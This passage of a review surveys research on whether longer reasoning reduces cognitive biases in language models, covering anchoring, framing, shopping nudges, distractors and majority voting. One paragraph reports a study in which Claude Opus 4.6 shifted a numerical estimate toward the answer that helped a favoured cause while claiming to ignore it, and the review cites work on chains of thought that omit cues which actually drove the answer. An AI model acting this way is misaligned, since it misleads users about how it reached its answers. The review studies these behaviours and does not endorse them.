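Kraishan tested the effect of longer reasoning more directly in October 2026, using 30 short decision scenarios from the tests of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. In each of four model families, the experiment compared a model that reasoned before answering with a similar one that answered at once. It ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking on and off. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so the experiment compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct.

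The reasoning models had limits of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens. Every model answered each version of a scenario ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 answers.

Setting a limit turned out to be a poor way of controlling how long a model reasons. Kraishan recorded the average number of reasoning tokens that each model actually used:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
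| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its limits but never came near the larger ones. GPT-5.1 accepts only a general level of effort, and the service that passed on the requests apparently turned all three limits into the same level. Relying on the requested limits would therefore have made it look as if GPT-5.1 had reasoned at three different lengths instead of one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to, and often exceeded the smallest limit. Because of these problems, Kraishan analysed the number of tokens the models used rather than the limits requested, and left out the zero-limit answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

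### What the extra reasoning changed

The reasoning models had higher average absolute bias scores than their partners in all four families, by between 0.015 (Qwen) and 0.056 (GPT-5.1). The average difference was +0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). A difference at least this large would arise about 16% of the time if reasoning had no effect (*p* = .157). These results don't show that reasoning increases bias, but they make a large average reduction on these scenarios unlikely.

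To test whether bias fell as reasoning grew, Kraishan related each model's bias score to

log₂(reasoning tokens + 1),

which rises by about one each time the number of tokens doubles. No model's absolute score fell reliably. Claude's evidence is the most useful, because its reasoning varied from nothing to about 800 tokens in response to the limits. Its score changed by +0.003 per doubling, which is indistinguishable from zero.

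The results for the other models are less informative about longer reasoning. GPT-5.1's score rose by 0.008 per doubling, a statistically reliable increase in this analysis, but the model effectively had only two reasoning settings, on and off. When Kraishan compared those two settings scenario by scenario, the difference was not reliable. It is unclear whether Qwen3's score changed. One analysis estimated a large fall of 0.066 per doubling, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that the fall was real, and a second analysis of the same data found no fall.

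The six biases differed greatly. Positive scores in the table below are shifts in the same direction as the human bias, and the *p*-values are adjusted for testing six biases at once.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Adjusted *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing effect | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
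| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing project because of what one has already invested, and loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Only anchoring was in the same direction as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with scores from +0.11 to +0.20, and was as strong after the longest reasoning as after none. More reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the six biases.

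### Biases that run backwards

A change in framing moved these models' choices by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people. Knipper and colleagues had found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models, though not the other biases. But a test that counts only human-like answers could miss this kind of reversal.

Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning has overcorrected the models, pushing them past neutrality. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test it, and the strongest reversal, on the loss-aversion scenarios, may not reflect bias. Kraishan notes that an agent who maximised expected winnings would also get a negative score on these scenarios. If so, the two versions of each scenario have different right answers, and a model that changes its answer between them isn't showing a bias. These five scenarios also contribute roughly a third of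 the average absolute score, so they considerably affect the comparison between reasoning models and their partners.

The direction of a framing effect can also depend on the scenario. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compared two reasoning models, o3 and a thinking version of Claude 4, with three models that answered without explicit reasoning. The models showed the usual human pattern in a scenario about a sports championship and the reverse in one about a career. Reasoning made no systematic difference. In a scenario about a business merger, o3 scored +0.08, the same as ordinary Claude 4, while the thinking version of Claude scored −0.24, close to GPT-4o's −0.20. Five scenarios from one set of management decisions are therefore a narrow basis for claiming that language models generally reverse the human framing effect.

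### Restating the anchor

Kraishan also tried a remedy for anchoring that takes less compute, adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It reduced anchoring by 0.015 on average, with reductions in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. The *p*-value was .057, just above the usual significance threshold of .05.

Five scenarios are too few to give a convincing result on this simple test, even if all five move in the same direction. If the instruction had no effect, each scenario would be equally likely to go up or down, and the chance of all five moving the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about .063, which is above the usual threshold of .05.

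The reduction is also small, about 9% of the average anchoring score. Kraishan contrasts it with reasoning, which did not reduce anchoring, but an effect of 0.015 would be easy to miss in that comparison too. The instruction is easy to try, but it leaves most of the anchoring in place.

Other limitations affect the whole experiment. It is reported in a preprint by a single author, and all of its scenarios come from one benchmark. Random noise may have inflated the absolute scores, although the signed scores showed no reliable benefit from reasoning either. The most important limitation is that the reasoning was short, averaging at most about 3,400 tokens for any scenario and fewer than 120 for GPT-5.1 at every setting. The results don't show what would happen if a model reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens.

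### Shopping for tomatoes

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read web pages and click for a user. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a simulated online grocery, each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, coffee and pasta. Half of the agents used no reasoning and half used high reasoning effort.

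Some agents found one product in each category already selected. Others saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted product half the time on average.

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nudge | 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
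| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning therefore weakened the effect of preselection and strengthened the effect of the label. High reasoning cut the odds of keeping the preselected product by about half and raised the odds of choosing the labelled product by about 70%. The changes look smaller when measured by how often the agents chose each product, because they followed both nudges so often.

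Halimeh and colleagues explain this with the two kinds of thinking that psychologists describe. An agent that thinks less is more likely to choose a preselected product, because it can do so by leaving the selection unchanged. A label about other customers affects the choice only if the agent considers it, and a longer chain of thought gives the agent more opportunity to do so.

However, following the label may not be a mistake. The agents were asked to select their preferred products for a meal with friends, and high customer satisfaction is a reasonable basis for choosing one brand of pasta over another, but preselection gives no information about the product itself. If the label counts as evidence, both changes could be improvements, because reasoning would have made the agents less responsive to an arbitrary feature and more responsive to a relevant one.

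The effect of reasoning also varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash agents kept the preselected product in 48% of choices, down from 84%, and 48% is the rate expected if the preselection had no effect. Reasoning raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini chose the labelled product from 91% to 99%, but it did not raise the rate for the larger GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time, with or without reasoning. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they treat the patterns as tentative.

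### Do computable answers make the difference?

Before the shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues asked the same six models to count how often a letter occurs in a word, a task with a definite answer. The high reasoning setting raised accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%, and most of the gain came from invented words, whose letter counts the models couldn't have memorised. In the shopping experiment, the same setting had mixed effects on the models' choices.

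This suggests a way to reconcile the results. Reasoning may help when a problem has an answer that the model can work out, and do much less when the answer is a judgement. A simple formula shows why this might happen. Suppose a model's answer is

(1 − *w*)*e* + *wa*,

where *e* is the estimate it would give without an anchor, *a* is the anchor and *w* is the anchor's pull. Two prompts with different anchors then produce answers that differ by *w* times the distance between the anchors, whatever *e* is.

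In an invented example, the manager is deciding how much of a budget to spend on social media, with *e* at 42% and *w* at 0.2. An anchor of 87% produces an answer of 51%, and an anchor of 12% produces 36%. If further reasoning about the market raises *e* to 60%, the answers become about 65% and 50%. They are still 15 points apart, so the reasoning may have improved the decision without reducing the bias. Similarly, in the negotiations, o1 got better prices than GPT-4o but lost just as much because of the anchor.

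Solving an equation is different because the working can completely replace the first impression. Once the model has written 2*x* = 0.10, the next step doesn't depend on the tempting answer of "10 cents", so *w* can fall to zero. The manager has no calculation that gives the right share of the budget, so the reasoning need not displace the anchor.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, provide some evidence for this division. They had two Qwen3 models answer questions immediately, then answer them again with full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and problem-solving, 26% to 32% of the initially wrong answers were exactly the same after reasoning. On MuSR, a set of story-based problems, about 60% were.

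Part of that difference may come from the test format. MuSR questions offer fewer options than MMLU-Pro questions, so a model that remains wrong is more likely to choose the same wrong option again. On DetectBench, which like MuSR tests reasoning from context, the figure was about 35%, much closer to the MMLU-Pro figure than to the MuSR one.

The division also has clearer exceptions. Gemini 3.5 Flash overcame the effect of the preselection, even though calculation can't settle which tomatoes to buy. QwQ was less influenced by the high opening price than the model it was compared with. Conversely, a model may fail to make a check that it could have made.

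*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge sources, including some with impossible statistics that a model could in principle detect by checking the numbers. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 32B, each with thinking on and off. In both modes, all four models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same scores as sources with valid ones.

The description of a source's methods mattered much more. Compared with a minimal description, a plausible one raised Opus's score for a source by 0.50 with thinking and 0.48 without. For Qwen the increase was 0.24 with thinking and 0.11 without, while for Haiku it was slightly smaller with thinking than without. So for thinking to reduce bias, the question must have a computable answer and the model must also treat it as something to compute, which is much more likely with a question about the price of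 a ball than with a request for an opinion of a source.

When a prompt supplies an explicit rule, irrelevant details may have little effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on nine scenarios governed by rules, comparing prompts with and without emotional stories. The stories did not change the outcome in any scenario. This fits the idea that a definite procedure protects against bias, but the experiment did not switch reasoning on and off, so reasoning may not have been what protected these models.

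### More capable models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. More capable models may use their reasoning better, but they are not always less biased. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) measured how far a misleading number in the prompt changed how many errors a model reported. When the number was too low, GPT-5.4 scored 1.93 on the paper's index of anchoring, and the older GPT-4o scored 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.07, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.46.

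The number hardly affected two Gemini models, which scored 0.17 and 0.12. But they still reported too few errors when the prompt included a count, so a low anchoring score didn't mean that they counted correctly. Because the comparison is between models, it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that newer and larger models can be more anchored than older or smaller ones, even when there is something to count.

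*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models for bias that comes from the model's own values. In one task, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend would send money to a good or bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. The bet doesn't affect the number of spots, but most of the models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold would help the good cause.

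Betley and colleagues reproduce one answer from Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort. The good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its chain of thought, the model first calculated 54 million, then 52.6 million, 48 million and 41 million, lowering its guess of the spots per giraffe along the way. Its final answer was 36 million, although it had repeatedly said it would ignore the bet. They found that Claude models often did this, revising an estimate until the good cause would get the money while claiming to give an unbiased answer.

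## When does thinking preserve an error or create one?

In Kraishan's experiment, longer reasoning left most biases about as strong as before. On some tasks, reasoning causes errors that the model would have avoided by answering at once. The model may use its chain of thought to justify an answer it had effectively reached already. It may replace a hard-to-describe pattern with a simple but wrong rule. Or the reasoning may give irrelevant details more chances to affect the answer.

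### Arguing for an answer already reached

Researchers can detect this with cues like those that Gupta and colleagues used. Suppose a cue makes a model switch from option A to option B. If its chain of thought argues for B on the merits and never mentions the cue, that argument can't fully explain the switch, because the options had the same merits when the model chose A. Turpin and colleagues described such unmentioned influences in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Chen and colleagues found them in newer models in 2025. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that models often write explanations for an answer they had already selected.

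*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested how much each written reasoning step changes a model's answer, using Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, on 100 everyday moral dilemmas. When the prompt contained a cue, most chains of thought had no step that made a real difference to the answer, so the cue had largely fixed the answer before the reasoning began. Larger models may behave differently.

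A model can also start from a wrong guess of its own. To measure such guesses, Dang and colleagues made reasoning models skip their chain of thought and answer immediately, 64 times per question. They then let the models reason normally. DeepSeek-R1's first guesses didn't determine its final answers. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems, its most common quick answer was right 3.3% of the time, and its reasoned answer 76.7% of the time.

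The guesses did affect how long the models reasoned. Dang and colleagues split the questions in half by how far the quick answers were from the final one. Across three models and three sets of questions, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1's quick guesses were around 20. The model soon worked out the correct answer, 211, but then used many more tokens to recheck it.

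Harder questions could have caused both the bad guesses and the long reasoning. But the models took about as long to reach their first complete answer whether the gap was large or small, which counts against this explanation. Dang and colleagues also tested deleting the question from the prompt as soon as a model reached an answer. The model wrote 31% to 53% less after that point with little change in accuracy, so much of the rechecking was unnecessary.

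So reasoning can overrule a first guess in mathematics, though this takes extra time. It did so less often on Shen and Yao's story-based problems. They also tested whether a model can recognise when further reasoning has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They took questions on which Qwen3-8B had reached one answer partway through and a different one at the end, hid which was which, and asked the model to choose. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 6.7% of the time on academic questions and never on the story-based ones. Asking this model to choose between its own answers would therefore rarely recover a correct answer it had abandoned.

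The evidence that longer reasoning reinforces false beliefs about facts is weaker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a small OpenAI model that began by expressing uncertainty, grew more confident as it reasoned, and still gave a wrong answer. On a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But these are shares of the total length, so if the high-effort reasoning was 2.7 times as long, the wrong answer would have appeared after about the same number of tokens in both cases.

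Some answers form during the reasoning rather than at the start. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used puzzles with several valid solutions, cut a model's reasoning at various points, and had the model continue repeatedly from each cut. The share of continuations that ended in the original solution grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out a value. An early choice of this kind can matter a great deal because later reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has, according to a survey of research on reasoning models by Hu, Gu and colleagues, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Some of the studies it covers, however, found that reflection prevents worse failures.

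Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because it answers before it reasons. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In one manual test, the prompt led the model to start with a short answer, "Walk". The reasoning that followed correctly said to drive, but the wrong answer was already on the user's screen. This is a single example, but the same can happen with any model that writes in order, because later tokens can't change earlier ones.

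### Trusting an impossible number

Reasoning may even identify a flaw and still leave the judgement almost unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst supported one estimate with a statistic that could not be right. One example was a retention rate of 75%, based on 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin of error for such a sample is

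1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) = 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points either way. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the one in the chat was nearly 60 times too narrow.

When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 this type of claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, it identified the flaw every time. They then measured how far the analyst moved the model's estimate in the group chat:

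influence = (*y* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*),

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. When nobody else agreed with the analyst, Opus scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones.

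In one case, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's narrow interval looked suspicious, but gave the analysis significant weight anyway and settled on 52% to 55%, about 86% of the way to the analyst's figure. In the customer retention scenarios, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its chains of thought, and still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. Opus questioned it in 15% and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those.

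The models behaved much the same with thinking on or off, so the chain of thought did not create this error. Measurements inside one model, Qwen3 32B, suggest where it came from. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's activity just before it began its answer, then tested them on a subject not used in training. The classifiers scored 0.83 at telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.52 at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. When the model received a claim alone, the score for statistics rose to 0.87. The network's activity apparently distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones when the model reviewed a single claim, but not when it had to combine several sources.

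### Patterns that are hard to put into words

In a 1990 experiment, people who described a face in words became worse at recognising it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse, and tested whether a chain of thought does the same to models. They tested models in use in 2024, so the results may not hold for those of 2026. The figures below are for one of these models, GPT-4o.

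| Task | Answering at once | With a chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judging when tilted cups will spill | 38% correct | 40% correct |
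| Choosing the best of four flats | 80% correct | 87% correct |

In the grammar task, a hidden set of rules determines which letters can follow which. The model saw 15 strings that obeyed the rules, then judged whether a new string did. Half of the new strings obeyed them, and the other half had one letter changed. Most models did worse with a chain of thought, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94% on the same problems when it answered immediately. GPT-4o's 23-point drop when it used a chain of thought is better evidence that reasoning itself lowers accuracy, because the 36-point gap is between two different models.

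A chain of thought may create an error by replacing many weak clues with one explicit rule. Suppose a string offers nine independent clues, each of which points the right way 70% of the time. A model that follows the majority of the clues will be right about 90% of the time, but one that relies on a single clue will be right only 70% of the time, however clearly it explains its judgement.

For the face task, Liu and colleagues generated five candidate pictures that all matched the same description, including the person's age group, eye colour and hair, so a model could tell them apart only by details that such a description leaves out. All six models scored lower with a chain of thought, although one of the drops could easily be due to chance. Even without reasoning, two of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their results mean little.

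In the task with exceptions, the model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each answer. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while each vehicle's number plate identified it uniquely. GPT-4o learned all the labels in about three rounds when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it kept returning to the general rule that seemed to explain the labels, even though the correct answers were already in the conversation. It got stuck at about eight out of ten, so it needed 331% more rounds on average. When it was explicitly told to match the number plates, it did as well with reasoning as without.

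The other tasks show why a human weakness doesn't always carry over to models. People become worse at noticing a contradiction if they first try to explain how both statements could be true. The participants in the original experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have learned from a lot of text about it. With reasoning, GPT-4o scored about 40 points higher on two of the three sets of statements, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly lower on the same two.

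In the task with cups, people do better when they imagine the movement than when they think about it in words. The models probably had no physical imagination for words to interfere with, and reasoning made no reliable difference. In the task with flats, people had to remember dozens of facts after seeing each for only a few seconds. The models had all the facts in the prompt and could add up the advantages, so reasoning usually helped. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which often failed to give an answer after a long chain of thought.

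Liu and colleagues also checked whether their choice of tasks had been a good guide to where reasoning hurts models. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought, and no sample showed an average fall in performance as large as the one in their own results. Human difficulties therefore help to predict where reasoning will hurt a model, provided that the model shares the limitation that causes the difficulty in people.

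### More steps, more distraction

Longer reasoning gives irrelevant information more chances to enter the argument. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an irrelevant number that then stays, 90% of chains will be free of such numbers after 10 steps, but only 61% after 50. The extra steps may improve the answer to a difficult problem enough to outweigh this risk, but they have little room to improve the answer to an easy one.

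In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with very easy questions. They might tell a model that it has an apple and an orange, add one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, it fell to about 80%.

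The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one, they told the model how much to reason. In the other, they let the model choose the length, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But confusion may lead a model to write more, so this comparison can't show that length caused the errors. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning under both methods, so the case against longer reasoning is stronger for that model. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved on the questions with code when told to reason more.

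Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One set of prompts imitated the birthday paradox by giving a 50.7% chance that two of the people in a room shared a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding more irrelevant statements tended to improve their accuracy, especially o3's, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. More distraction is therefore not always worse, because its effect depends on what solution the prompt suggests.

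Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades poorly in this dataset. The effect largely disappeared when the prompt included examples of students with their actual grades. Even without examples, results varied between models, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning.

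On standard arithmetic tests, by contrast, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. However, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar effect of distractors on less artificial tasks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the benchmarks, one with questions that combine several facts and one that simulates customer service. After the researchers added misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This study also compared long and short answers to the same question, so confusion that made the answers longer may again explain some of the difference.

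Even without distractors, accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls beyond a certain length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews several studies of this pattern. One of them explains it by small errors that accumulate with each step. In that study, the best length was shorter for more capable models.

### Common sense and other people's beliefs

Thinking only slightly improved two models' accuracy on puzzles with a familiar but wrong answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such puzzles in 20 categories. In one, the model must decide whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 77.3% to 80.3%, and GPT-5.4's from 70.7% to 74.0%.

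The results varied much more within categories. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about social intentions and lowered it by the same amount on questions about everyday physics. But each category has only five questions. Tang reports running each question ten times, while the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three. With three runs, each category has 15 answers, so a 26.7-point change is a difference of four answers, which could come from just two questions. The benchmark shows that thinking did not solve these puzzles, but it is weak evidence that thinking harms a particular kind of common sense.

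Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested whether reasoning helps models work out what other people believe. Compared with similar models without reasoning, reasoning models did better on one benchmark, did worse on another, and had mixed results on a third, HiToM. The hardest HiToM questions involve several layers of belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks an object is. On these questions, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

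Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning breaks down on complex social questions, but their limit on response length may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about 2,000 tokens at four to five characters per token. Some of these responses may have been wrong only because they reached the limit before the model gave its answer.

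Some reasoning did help on HiToM. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when Gong and colleagues stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, compared with 55.8% without reasoning and 48.1% with its usual reasoning. The limit on answers might explain why the usual reasoning did so badly, but not why moderate reasoning did better than none.

### When to expect reasoning to help

Researchers designed or selected many of these tasks because they expected reasoning to fail on them, so they provide little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. Hu and colleagues describe exceptional results for reasoning models in mathematics, coding and logic. Liu and colleagues cite a large review in which a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems, and sometimes made models worse at tasks such as classifying texts.

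Simple arithmetic shows when reasoning pays. Let *a* be the share of questions a model gets right by answering at once, *c* the share of its wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that reasoning spoils. Its accuracy after reasoning is

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* when

*c*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

DeepSeek-R1's quick answers were right on only 1 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so reasoning could make at most one right answer wrong. With reasoning, it got 23 right, so it corrected 22 or 23 of the 29 wrong answers. GPT-4o started at 87.5% on the artificial grammars, where reasoning had to correct wrong answers at seven times the rate it changed right ones to wrong just to break even (0.875/0.125 = 7). It made at least 26% of the right answers wrong, so even correcting every wrong answer would not have made up for the loss. Claude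 Opus 4 could already count two fruits almost perfectly, so reasoning could hardly improve its accuracy but could reduce it.

Thinking can make a model less accurate even when its quick answers are often wrong. GPT-4o recognised only 64% of the faces when it answered at once, and it did worse when it reasoned first. Besides initial accuracy, it matters whether written steps can supply something the quick answer lacked. A calculation, a logical deduction or a running total of the advantages of four flats often can, but a verbal description of a face usually can't.

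Reasoning is therefore likely to help when quick answers are often wrong and the model can replace them with a written calculation or deduction. It is more likely to do harm when quick answers are already reliable, when the useful evidence is hard to put into words, or when the prompt contains much tempting but irrelevant material. Developers can check this for their own task by running the same questions with and without reasoning. If reasoning corrects 20 answers out of 200 and spoils 5, accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points.

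That check only works if somebody knows the right answers. When nobody does, as with the marketing manager's budget, developers have to compare the answers the model gives to paired prompts.

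## Can slow reasoning be more reliable than the quick judgements it is built from?

A chain of thought is built from quick predictions, and if they share a bias, a longer chain might only repeat it. Whether deliberation can be more reliable depends on what kind of errors the predictions contain and how the reasoning procedure combines the predictions.

### Taking a vote

One simple procedure is to ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. Suppose that 11 independent judgements choose between two answers, each with a probability *q* of being wrong. The majority is wrong when at least six of them are wrong, which has a probability of

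Σ C(11, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(11 − *k*), summed over *k* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judgements out of 11.

| Each judgement is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |
| 55% of the time | 63% | 84% |

Under the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, majority voting makes judgements more reliable if they are usually right and less reliable if they are usually wrong. If a model makes an intuitive error more than half the time, voting over its answers therefore makes that error more common.

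A majority vote can be wrong more often than its voters are on average, even when their average error rate is below 50%. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on half of its questions and 70% of the time on the other half, for an average of 40%. A majority vote over 11 of its answers will almost never be wrong on the first half, but it will be wrong 92% of the time on the second, which raises the overall error rate to 46%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows without limit, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that something they all share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

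Language models often share their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Asking one model repeatedly can add even less than asking several models. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of those voters.

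*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three models that independently made the same mistake. They had to decide whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Their sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in one version of the bill and over $200 billion more in the other. All three models noticed this, but they answered wrongly because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. All three tended to be cautious, so a vote among them could not have corrected the error.

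### Taking an average

For numerical estimates, a procedure can take the average instead of a vote. Let *b* be the bias that all the estimates share, *v* their variance (a measure of how widely they scatter) and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of *n* estimates has a variance of

[*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*]/*n*² = *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*n*,

so its expected squared error is

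*b*² + *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*n*.

Only the last term shrinks as *n* grows. In an invented example, a high anchor raises estimates of a used car's price by £500 on average, the estimates have a standard deviation of £1,000, and *r* is 0.2. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is £1,118 for one estimate and £723 for the average of 11. Averaging more estimates never brings it below £671. The £500 bias would remain even if *r* were 0.

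The correlation also limits how much each extra estimate adds. With no shared bias, *n* estimates with correlation *r* are worth only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, as *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) points out, eight attempts are worth 2.6. In that paper, giving each attempt at a competition maths problem a different strategy did not overcome this limit. When attempts are correlated, one longer attempt may be a better use of the same computing power. In the simplified mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), many short attempts did better at correlations of 0 and 0.2, and one long attempt did better at 0.5 and 0.8.

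Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these terms directly in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that require rough numerical estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten because the correct answers ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers.

A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around the same wrong value, and the distance between that value and the truth differed from question to question. In the formula, *b* is the average of this distance, and *rv* is how much it varies between questions. For the typical model, this variation between questions made up 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question.

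Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as people also tend to do when they judge magnitudes. This trend was part of the error the models shared, but it explained only about 17% of the variation between questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not tell whether the rest came from similar training text or from the questions themselves. Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6%, although no mixture beat the most accurate model alone.

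The models also saw each other's answers and revised their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error that the answers shared had not changed, so the agreement was not a sign of accuracy. The prompts asked for reasoning, but the models were fairly small and had their thinking modes switched off, so larger reasoning models may do better.

### Long chains and the value of checking

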